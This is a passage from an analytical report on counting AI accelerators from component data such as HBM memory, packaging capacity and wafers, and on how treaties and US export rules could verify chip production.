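| Meta MTIA 300 | 216 GB | 0.61 | 2.8 |

The same memory could support over four times as much computing power in H100s as in MTIA 300s. Analysts can also easily miscount chips when designs change. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, so an analyst who assumed that this memory had gone into H200s would count about twice as many chips as Nvidia made.

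### How large the HBM market is

The memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately from other memory revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore starts from Micron's estimates of the whole HBM market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated a similar $36 billion for 2025, though its analysts had presumably seen Micron's number.

To divide each year into quarters, Epoch AI uses one company at a time:

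world HBM market = company's HBM revenue ÷ company's share of the market

Micron said its HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter ending in August 2025. Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $9.5 billion in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 21% for Micron. If Micron's share were 19%, the market would be about $10.5 billion, and at 23% it would be $8.7 billion.

The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, which must have estimated the whole market to calculate them. Dividing by these shares therefore partly reproduces Counterpoint's own total. This is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

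| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $11.2 billion | $35.1 billion |

Epoch AI then estimates how much of this supply Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used, by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the memory per chip and the price per gigabyte. It estimates that the four companies together used about 66% in 2024 and 90% in 2025. Most of the increase came from Nvidia, whose use of HBM rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion as it sold more chips with more memory in each.

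The residual is the part of the memory supply that matches no known chip. It was about $5.9 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. In principle, an undeclared chip programme would appear in this residual.

### The unmatched memory of late 2024

In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of the world's supply, matched none of the four designers' chips, though Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the share at about 38%. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, ahead of the US export controls. Samsung is thought to have sent seven million stacks to China in December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion, assuming 16 GB per stack and $12–15 per gigabyte. Those stacks would account for between half and two-thirds of the unmatched HBM.

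In the first quarter of 2025, the unmatched residual fell by $1.7 billion to about $940 million, or 15% of supply. World supply had fallen by $1 billion, while the four American designers used roughly $700 million more. That is roughly what would be expected if a large group of Chinese buyers had suddenly left the market.

It is probably the best public evidence that component data can reveal buyers who publish nothing. But the 36% is less striking next to the rest of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 64–68% of HBM throughout the year, so the residual was at least 32% in every quarter. The percentage alone would have shown little change in December.

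The increase is clearer in dollars. The residual grew by roughly $1 billion in the fourth quarter, from about $1.6–1.8 billion in the third. That is less than the estimated value of Samsung's December shipments, so some other part of the residual must have shrunk or one of the estimates is wrong.

The residual may have been high all year partly because Chinese companies started buying early. AI Frontiers writes that the US government had signalled the controls for nine months, and that Huawei and Baidu had collected six million stacks from Samsung before the final rush. At Epoch AI's prices, 13 million stacks would be worth $2.5–3.1 billion, about half the residual for 2024. Some of the other half probably went to designers outside Epoch AI's model, such as Microsoft.

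Epoch AI also knew about the stockpile when it interpreted the residual. The two are reasonably consistent, but that doesn't show an analyst could have inferred the stockpile from the residual alone.

### Timing, inventories and model error

The same rise and fall could have happened without any Chinese stockpile. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the memory in each quarter's chips to the previous quarter to account for an eight-week delay between packaging and shipping, but it considers 8–16 weeks plausible. If the delay were 13 weeks, all the memory in chips sold in early 2025 would count as used in late 2024. Because chip sales were growing, this would raise the four designers' use in late 2024 and lower the residual.

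Inventories are a more serious problem. Epoch AI adds Nvidia's stored HBM only to the second half of 2025, based on Nvidia's accounts from January 2026. If Nvidia bought extra memory in late 2024 and packaged it a few months later, the model would show too much unmatched memory in the first period and too little in the second, and a Chinese stockpile could produce the same pattern.

Small errors in the size of the market also become large errors in the residual. If the market in the last quarter of 2024 was $6.75 billion instead of $7.5 billion (10% smaller), and the four designers used the same amount, the residual would be $1.9 billion (28% smaller).

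The stockpile explanation is better supported than any of these, and it also matches what teardowns found inside Huawei's chips. But these alternatives make it hard to tell how much of the $2.65 billion was Chinese demand.

### What South Korea's export statistics separate

Export records could help because they don't depend on estimates of how many chips Nvidia or Google made. South Korea's are the most useful, since Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their HBM there. The usual export category, "multi-chip packages", excludes most ordinary memory. But it covers both HBM and mobile memory, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025), so a change in phone production can look like a change in AI chip production.

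KED Global also breaks its data down by the area around each factory, which helps separate Samsung's exports from SK Hynix's. In January 2025, the first month of the export controls, multi-chip exports fell 62.3% from the month before in the areas with Samsung's plants and 29.8% in SK Hynix's areas. This fits the stockpile explanation, because Samsung was the main supplier to China. The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* put China's share of Samsung's HBM exports at about 20% and reported that SK Hynix sold mostly to the United States.

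But South Korea's multi-chip exports to Taiwan also halved in January, from $2.03 billion to $994 million. The controls were aimed at China, so they can't directly explain this drop. Analysts attributed it to seasonal demand, and January also had fewer working days. Evidently, exports can halve in a month for reasons unrelated to Chinese stockpiling.

The estimates of Samsung's HBM supply are a better match. *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* (Chiang and Strom) cites an estimate of just over 2 billion gigabits for the last quarter of 2024 and a forecast of around 1 billion for the next. (The article gives the unit as gigabytes, but 2 billion gigabytes would have cost more than the world's entire HBM supply for 2024.) The expected drop is about 125 million GB, close to the 112 million GB in seven million 16 GB stacks. However, Samsung blamed both the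 export restrictions and customers who were waiting for improved products.

Some newer series list HBM separately. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) has a South Korean HBM tracker, which was up 187% in April from a year earlier. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea attributes about 77% of the country's recent export growth to four memory products, including HBM. These figures may still be based on the multi-chip category, which includes some mobile memory.

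Export figures are also in dollars, which is a problem when prices change quickly. SemiAnalysis found that the value of South Korea's memory exports rose 262% in the year to April 2026, while the combined weight of memory exports from South Korea, China and Taiwan stayed roughly flat, so most of the growth came from higher prices. An analyst who divided 2026 exports by a 2025 price would count far too much memory and therefore far too many chips.

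### Where the memory goes

South Korean statistics show where HBM is exported, but that is usually where it is packaged. The Bank of Korea found that Taiwan's share of South Korean chip exports rose from 9.0% in 2022 to 19.9% in 2025, according to Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026). TSMC does most of the packaging there. HBM for a TPU and HBM for an Nvidia chip both appear as exports to Taiwan, and neither record shows which data centre will get the finished chip.

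Memory export data could still help inspectors find new packaging sites. The Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* reports that South Korean chip exports to Malaysia nearly doubled in the first ten months of 2025. SemiAnalysis links the growth in memory exports there to Intel, which packages chips in Malaysia using EMIB. In August 2026, DIGITIMES relayed SemiAnalysis's finding that HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan towards Malaysia. An analyst who counted only TSMC's packaging would miss accelerators made with that memory.

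Exports to China are harder to interpret because China buys so much other memory. It took 50.1% of South Korea's memory exports in 2025, and nearly all of that must have been ordinary memory, because US controls blocked most legal HBM sales to China that year. A sale of a few hundred thousand stacks probably wouldn't stand out in the multi-chip category, but one as large as Samsung's in December 2024 should, since it would equal about two-thirds of that month's exports to Taiwan.

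Smugglers can also disguise HBM as another product. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple processors, and buyers in China could then detach the memory. South Korea would have recorded an ordinary shipment to Taiwan, and Taiwan would probably have recorded an export of processors.

Taiwan's own statistics are less useful because they combine HBM with other kinds of DRAM. Taiwan News reports DRAM imports of NT$994.9 billion (about $32 billion), apparently for the first nine months of 2025, and attributes the growth largely to South Korean HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the entire world HBM market was only $24 billion in those months. At least a quarter of Taiwan's DRAM imports must therefore have been other kinds of memory, and the real share was probably higher because some HBM went to other countries.

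SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook Sample* (2026) uses Taiwan's memory imports from South Korea as an indicator of TSMC's HBM use. The import figures are a reasonable way to see whether demand is rising, but they can't be used to count HBM stacks because they cover every kind of memory chip.

### How many accelerators the 2025 residual could hide

The 10% residual in 2025, $3.5 billion of unmatched HBM, would be about 233 million GB at $15 per gigabyte. That is enough for roughly 1.1 million accelerators with 216 GB each, before packaging losses. They would come to about 650,000 H100-equivalents if they were all MTIA 300s, or 2.8 million if they were all Maia 200s. The higher figure is more than all the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Newer HBM may cost more than $15 per gigabyte, which would lower both totals.

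The residual may also be much smaller than $3.5 billion. Epoch AI cites TrendForce's estimates of how much HBM each designer used in 2025, which add up to 95% of the market instead of 90%:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Residual | 10% | 5% |

TrendForce's and Epoch AI's shares differ by no more than three percentage points for any designer, but the residual in one column is twice the residual in the other. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, so extra Trainium2s are unlikely to explain why TrendForce's share for Amazon is a third higher than Epoch AI's. Amazon's suppliers may have bought memory before they needed it, or the two firms may have used different prices.

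Epoch AI also ran a separate calculation that shifted the supply window back eight weeks to match the chips that companies shipped in 2025. This lowered the relevant HBM supply from $35 billion to $31.6 billion, a change almost as large as the entire residual. The four designers' share was still above 90% because the demand figure covered the shifted period too.

Epoch AI's simulation gives about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use in 2025 exceeds the world's supply. Some HBM was therefore probably unmatched that year, but the amount is very uncertain. Estimates for single quarters are even less certain. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used about 97% of supply, which leaves roughly $340 million, but Epoch AI's range for the unused HBM in Nvidia's inventory that quarter spans about $800 million.

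### Memory bought in one year and used in another

The residual fell in 2025, although Huawei probably made more accelerators that year than in 2024. Huawei was mainly using memory it had already bought. A low residual is poor evidence that nobody is building undeclared chips, since a builder could have bought the memory years earlier.

An analyst can partly fix this by adding up the residuals for several years. The total would include any memory still in storage, which an inspector would want to know about anyway. But the errors also add up. Overestimating world supply by 5% each year would add $2.7 billion of nonexistent HBM to the total for 2024 and 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that is enough for about 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses.

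The accounts of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also leave out memory made in China, so they can't be used to choose between estimates of Chinese output, which differ widely. AI Frontiers estimated in February that Chinese companies could make about seven million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for around 600,000 accelerators if each needs eight stacks and 70% of packages work. (It calls them "dies", but the arithmetic works only for stacks.) Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI gave far lower estimates, at one to two million. Some of the difference comes from the delay between making memory and finishing a chip.

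### Accelerators without HBM

Every major AI chip maker uses HBM, as AI Frontiers writes, but not in all of its chips. Meta's early MTIA chips and Huawei's Ascend 950PR use ordinary memory, and chips from the start-ups Groq and Cerebras keep data mainly in memory on the logic chip.

The 950PR, the largest known example, gives a rough idea of how much these chips matter. Epoch AI estimates that it will account for about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, they would add 18 million in 2026. If the world's stock instead kept doubling every seven months from 20 million, it would grow by about 46 million. The 950PR would make up 2.1% of the new computing power in the slower case and 0.8% in the faster one.

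Meta may have added more MTIA 200s during the year, but even 180,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the highest realistic estimate for all its older chips, would raise the total only to 1.2–3.1%. There are no good public counts for Groq or Cerebras, and Nvidia also sells some data-centre cards with ordinary graphics memory. If these together added another 500,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be about 2–6%.

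Accelerators without HBM therefore provided perhaps 1–3% of the computing power added in 2026. The upper end is less certain because of the missing counts, and the estimate for the 950PR depends on Huawei meeting its production target.

The gap is far larger for China. The 950PR accounts for about 43% of the Ascend computing power that Epoch AI expects in 2026, so an HBM count could capture nearly all of the world's AI computing power and still miss almost half of Huawei's.

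The gap matters somewhat less for an agreement about training, because neither the 950PR nor the MTIA 200 is mainly a training chip. But chips without HBM may become more common. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, which gives designers a reason to use other kinds of memory where they can. An agreement that relied on HBM records would also give any party that wanted to hide computing power a reason to avoid HBM, even if the resulting chips were slower.

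## What the cases share, and how many chips could be missed

HBM records would work well for counting some of these chips but would miss others entirely. The table compares the evidence for the four programmes, with Nvidia as a control because it reports its sales and has disclosed some chip totals.

| Chip | Best public evidence | Who has the exact number | Range of estimates | Check against a true figure | Best component to count |
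|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom's revenue | Google and Broadcom | 261,000–628,000 (Q1 2026) | none | CoWoS |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's own total | Amazon | 1.3–2.7 million (end of 2025) | 1.4 million, unaudited | CoWoS |
| Meta MTIA | the phrase "hundreds of thousands" | Meta | 200,000–1 million (March 2026) | none | wafers for older chips, HBM for newer ones |
| Huawei Ascend | imported parts | Huawei | 200,000–805,000 (2025) | none | HBM, except for the 950PR |
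| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Nvidia's revenue | Nvidia | 580,000–797,000 (Q4 2024) | 4 million to October 2025 | HBM |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's simulations produced those for TPUs, Trainium2 and Nvidia, while Huawei's spans rival estimates and Meta's spans the possible meanings of the phrase. Still, Nvidia's range is narrower than the others, with a top 1.4 times its bottom, compared with two to five times for the rest.

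In all four programmes, analysts combine a disclosed number, often one given to investors, with an unpublished one. For TPUs the unpublished number is the price, and for Trainium2 it was Anthropic's share of the chips. For Huawei it is the share of China's imported memory that went into Ascends. These unpublished numbers caused most of the uncertainty.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the same problem if it relied on sales records. They propose collecting several years of records from chip makers and distributors, and name Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, Cerebras and Groq. Google, Amazon and Meta aren't on the list, and even if they were, their sales records would omit the chips they kept for themselves.

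The best component to count is usually the scarcest one, because companies rarely leave it unused. Epoch AI considers HBM the main near-term limit on Huawei's output. For the large American designers, Epoch AI estimates that the bottleneck moved from CoWoS in late 2024 to HBM a year later, so an inspector would have to keep checking which component to count.

### Nvidia's chips are also hard to count

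Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. For the same period, Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, even though Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter and comments on how much came from each chip generation.

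Huang's actual figure was 6 million dies. Epoch AI's estimate would be about 5.1 million dies, so rounding can't explain the gap.

The two errors almost cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low, but the error in computing power is larger because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model underestimates computing power by roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 7%.

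Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. The 300,000 extra Hoppers would have cost about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. That money would buy about 226,000 Blackwells at $37,000 each, roughly half of the missing 460,000. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be slightly too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes.

Because of the Blackwell gap, an analyst searching for unknown chips could easily mistake memory in ordinary Nvidia chips for evidence of a hidden programme. The missing Blackwells would contain 192–288 GB of HBM each, worth $1.3–2.0 billion in total at $15 per gigabyte. That is 38–57% of the $3.5 billion of HBM that matched no known chip in 2025. The real share is probably smaller, because Nvidia bought some of this memory in 2024 and Epoch AI's component model separately adds Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025.

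Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was about 80% too high, and its first Blackwell estimate was 15% too low. Two cases are too few to establish a typical error for either kind of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPU stock is equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1–4.5 million. A 15% error in that estimate, as with Blackwell, would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

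### How many chips a 1% error could hide

The example below uses Epoch AI's component totals for 2025 to calculate how many accelerators would go uncounted if each total were wrong by 1%. Epoch AI hasn't published this calculation. The example assumes an accelerator like Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with two large dies and 192 GB of HBM, and again counts it as 2.5 H100s.

| Component | Total for 2025 | 1% of the total | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
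|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm logic wafers | 3.83 million wafers | 38,000 wafers | 740,000 | 1.85 million |
| CoWoS packaging at TSMC | 644,000 wafers | 6,400 wafers | 96,000 | 240,000 |
| HBM | $35.1 billion | $350 million | 120,000 | 300,000 |

For logic wafers, the calculation assumes 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 65%:

38,000 × 60 × 0.65 ÷ 2 ≈ 740,000 accelerators

Sixty dies per wafer is about right for an 800 mm² die. The yield is much less certain, and values of 50–85% would give 570,000 to 970,000 accelerators. The type of chip matters even more. At 130 dies per wafer and the same 65% yield, 38,000 wafers would make 3.2 million of Meta's MTIA 200s, which have only one die each. That is about 580,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the figure in the table.

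The packaging calculation assumes 15 packages per wafer. If all the packages were the largest size, about nine would fit on a wafer, and the number of accelerators would fall to 58,000. The main uncertainty in the HBM calculation is the price. Epoch AI gives a general range of $10–20 per gigabyte, which would put the result between 91,000 and 182,000 accelerators.

The totals are uncertain by more than 1%. Epoch AI gets its world total for logic wafers by dividing TSMC's output by TSMC's share of world capacity, which it puts at 85–95%. At the low end of that range, the total would be about 6% higher than the central estimate, enough for 4.4 million more accelerators. The analysts' figures for CoWoS capacity could be off by about 7% in either direction, or nearly 700,000 accelerators. Micron's and Goldman Sachs's estimates of the HBM market differ by 3%, enough for about 360,000 accelerators.

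### Material balance

Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem. Some plants handle plutonium as a powder or liquid, so inspectors can't count it item by item. They calculate a material balance instead:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Even if nobody has taken any material, the result is almost never zero, because weighing and chemical sampling are imperfect. Inspectors compare it with the measurement error they expect and investigate if it is too large to be a likely accident. This is difficult at large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, while the International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

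Epoch AI's residual for HBM is a rough material balance, but it lacks most of the opening and closing inventories, including all of Google's and Amazon's.

Epoch AI's simulation also allows an estimate of how large a hidden programme would have to be to stand out. The 2025 residual is $3.5 billion, with a 5% chance of being below zero. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, that implies a standard error of about $2.1 billion, which would buy enough memory for 740,000 B200s.

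Suppose inspectors had a complete list of legitimate chips, with the same standard error, and wanted at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would have to ignore any unexplained HBM worth less than about $3.5 billion, enough for 1.2 million B200s. A hidden programme would have to be twice that size for them to have a 95% chance of catching it. That is about 2.4 million B200s, or 6 million H100-equivalents, which is more computing power than Google owned at the end of 2025.

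Counting from packaging capacity works somewhat better. If fewer than 1% of Epoch AI's runs exceeded TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025, the standard error is below 36,000 wafers, or 540,000 accelerators. Inspectors could then reliably detect a hidden programme of about 1.8 million accelerators. But unused capacity would look the same as hidden chips.

These limits apply to estimates made from public data. Inspectors with access to company records should do much better, because they could replace the largest assumptions with measurements.

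### What combining the counts gains

A hidden programme would need all the components in roughly fixed proportions. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 B200-type accelerators would require about 5,100 logic wafers, 6,700 packaging wafers and $290 million of HBM. If only one of these were unaccounted for, an inspector would have reason to look for an explanation other than a hidden programme. This helps to interpret the unmatched HBM of late 2024. The four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity at the time, so TSMC was unlikely to be joining that memory to somebody else's chips. The memory probably went into storage or to a packager elsewhere, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

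Combining counts can also reduce random error. If the errors in the HBM and packaging counts were independent, the best weighted average of the two would have a standard error of about 436,000 accelerators, roughly a fifth less than that of the packaging count alone. Adding the wafer count would reduce the standard error by less than 2%, because the wafer count's own error is much larger.

But the errors aren't independent, because Epoch AI's figures for all three components start from the same chip counts. If Epoch has counted 100,000 too few TPUs, it will find too much unexplained HBM, packaging and silicon, in the same proportions that a hidden programme would produce. The three counts would then agree, which would make a hidden programme seem more likely even if none existed.

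The correlation between the errors in the HBM and packaging counts isn't known. If it were 0.5, for example (1 would mean the errors always moved together), combining the two counts would reduce the standard error by only about 3% compared with using packaging alone.

The counts share other assumptions. Epoch AI uses many of the same prices and yields to count TPUs and to convert them into components, so a wrong memory price affects both steps. An independent check would need a chip count that didn't use these prices, such as one based on a list of serial numbers.

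### Comparing the errors with facilities and treaty limits

Whether these errors matter depends on the smallest hidden group of chips the agreement has to catch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it. It uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

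The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tried a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed facilities of 10,000–100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

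They also give a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a named company as owner. They expect researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

The count should be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents and says this is roughly 25% of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. A million H100-equivalents would be 400,000 B200s but more than 5 million MTIA 200s. An inspector who assumed that a million H100-equivalents meant a million physical chips could therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

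The bound is also weaker for in-house chips than it seems. Epoch AI assumes that TPUs belong to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, so they count as traced even though nobody has confirmed which buildings they are in. The range for Google's TPU stock is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than the entire bound. The calculation also excludes chips missing from Epoch AI's total, such as Meta's.

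The records for Nvidia's chips are also not accurate enough to support a firm limit on how many chips could be missed. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range for chips smuggled into China that goes up to 1.6 million. A million is a reasonable guess at the scale of the untraced stock, but the true figure could be larger.

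The treaty proposals set much smaller limits. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten list two that limit computing speed: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). The table converts their limits using the H100's 16-bit speed. Its last column shows how many clusters of each size could be built from the 300,000 H100-equivalents that a 1% error in HBM might hide.

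| Limit | Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations at full speed | Clusters hidden by a 1% HBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 2 years | 18,750 |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | about 100 | 117 days | 3,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licensing | about 1,000 | 12 days | 300 |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | about 10,000 | 1.2 days | 30 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | about 100,000 | 3 hours | 3 |

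A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is especially difficult for inspectors because it is probably too small to find from above, yet it could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in under two weeks at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. It needs only 400 B200s, whose memory would cost about $1.2 million, or 0.003% of the HBM sold in 2025. A component count is unlikely to be accurate enough to detect such a small amount, even with full access to company records.

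Finding even a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would require an HBM count accurate to about 0.03%. Component counts are therefore poorly suited to finding individual clusters, but better suited to estimating the most computing power a country could have hidden in total, which inspectors can't learn from satellite images of known sites.

The same error also matters more for Chinese companies' total than for Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. The 300,000 H100-equivalents from a 1% error in HBM would be nearly 30% of that total and about 6% of Google's.

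The danger from missing chips also depends on the training limit. At full speed, 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both propose banning training only above 10^27 operations, and a run that size would take the same chips about 39 days. That higher limit would give inspectors more time to discover a miscount, but it would also permit training runs a thousand times larger.

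## Who holds the production records, and how an agreement could use them

Broadcom knows how many TPUs it delivered to Google in the first quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI can only give a wide range. If an agreement gave inspectors Broadcom's delivery records, they could replace that range with a single number. They would then have to check that the number was accurate, which might require visiting the factories.

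Company records and physical inspection would each remove some of the unknowns that make public estimates so uncertain:

| Unknown | Public estimates | Company records | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | a guess, often 50–85% for dies | test results for each wafer | retests of a sample of rejected dies |
| Customer | inferred from revenue and analysts' reports | the name on the order | dies inside finished chips, which can expose a false name |
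| Product mix | inferred from launch dates | quantities by model | the models that actually leave the factory |
| Stored parts | mostly missing | warehouse records | a count of what is on the shelves |

Records would help most with yield and product mix, and less with identifying the real customer. When Huawei bought wafers through Sophgo, TSMC's order book presumably listed Sophgo as the customer. An inspector would have counted the dies correctly but attributed them to Sophgo. Teardowns of Huawei's accelerators showed where the dies had gone.

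### What the companies probably keep

A foundry moves wafers through its factory in batches of up to 25, called lots. It has to track each lot through hundreds of steps, so TSMC can probably work out how many wafers of each design it finished in a given week. TSMC also has the test results and invoices.

Packaging companies handle dies and memory that often belong to someone else, so they have good reason to account for every part, including the ones they ruin. Memory makers have shipment records. Broadcom's delivery records are probably the best single source for TPUs up to the v7, and MediaTek's for the TPU 8t.

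All of this is inferred from what the companies need to run their businesses, and little is public about how long they keep such records. US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. That would be long enough for most purposes, because if the world's AI computing power has kept doubling every seven months, chips more than three years old make up less than 3% of it. Gaps in older records would matter more for a count of physical chips than for an estimate of computing power.

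### The US foundry rule

The existing rule closest to a duty to report AI chip production is the foundry due diligence rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The bureau's rules apply to TSMC in Taiwan because TSMC's factories depend on American technology.

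Under the rule, a foundry has to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes for another company is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on the bureau's approved list.
- The designer is "authorized", which means it is based in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent company, and has agreed to give the foundry information about itself.
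- An approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has few enough transistors to fall outside the restrictions.

The foundry must report to the bureau every quarter on the restricted chips it makes for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer, product names, model numbers if known, and quantity sold. The first covered February to April 2025.

A baseline inventory needs almost exactly this information, but the reports omit Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. The original approved list has 33 designers, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as their design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Foundries still have to vet these companies, but they report quarterly quantities only for authorized designers, which the bureau knows less well. OpenAI wasn't on the original list, so coverage of its Jalapeño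 chip may depend on whether the bureau treats OpenAI or Broadcom as the designer.

The reports don't cover Ascends either, because a company headquartered in China can't become an authorized designer. Coverage will also shrink, because a designer drops out of the reports once it joins the approved list.

Extending the reports to every designer would be a fairly small legal step, since the bureau already says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raise security concerns. But the reports would still leave out unfinished wafers, rejected dies and parts in storage, and memory makers don't file these reports. The reports also go only to the US government, and China is unlikely to accept a count that only American officials can check.

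The rule was still in force in early December 2026. The original text let designers qualify as authorized until 13 April 2026 without applying for the approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended that deadline to 31 December. After that, a designer must have applied to qualify, and its authorized status lasts 180 days from the application.

A further rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removes most of a separate Biden-era rule on AI exports but keeps the presumption about advanced chips. It also narrows the ways around that presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The government sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies in other countries, according to the Korean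 newspaper ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026). In June, two senators had asked for tighter limits on foundries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's summary lists no new duty to report the chips that foundries make for Google or Amazon. But the November rule may create records of some in-house chips sent abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. TPUs shipped to a Google data centre in Singapore would therefore probably appear in a report to the US government, but TPUs shipped to one in Iowa would not.

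It is less clear how strictly the government enforces the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called for enforcement of a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers, which is apparently the same rule.

### Counting new chips as they leave the factory

An agreement could go much further than the American rule. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, and of the later testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would have to stop wherever it couldn't be monitored. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

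Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a more detailed scheme. He presents it as a demonstration that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and not as a policy recommendation. It covers three ways a country might produce chips in secret:

| Way to hide production | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Under-report a known factory's output | instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, monitoring of everything that leaves |
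| Put undeclared machines in a known factory | inspections, comparison of the building with its plans, checks on purchases and shipments |
| Build a secret factory | satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factory exits. Scher and colleagues note that for 13 years inspectors could watch former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it.

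Chips are much easier to carry out of a factory than missiles. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, so inspectors would have to check hand luggage as well as lorries. If the wafers were for the B200-type chip used earlier to compare component errors, one box would hold enough working dies for about 490 accelerators, or 1,200 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could also look for missing dies at the packaging plant, because the dies are useless until someone joins them to memory. That helps less with chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory, like Meta's MTIA 200.

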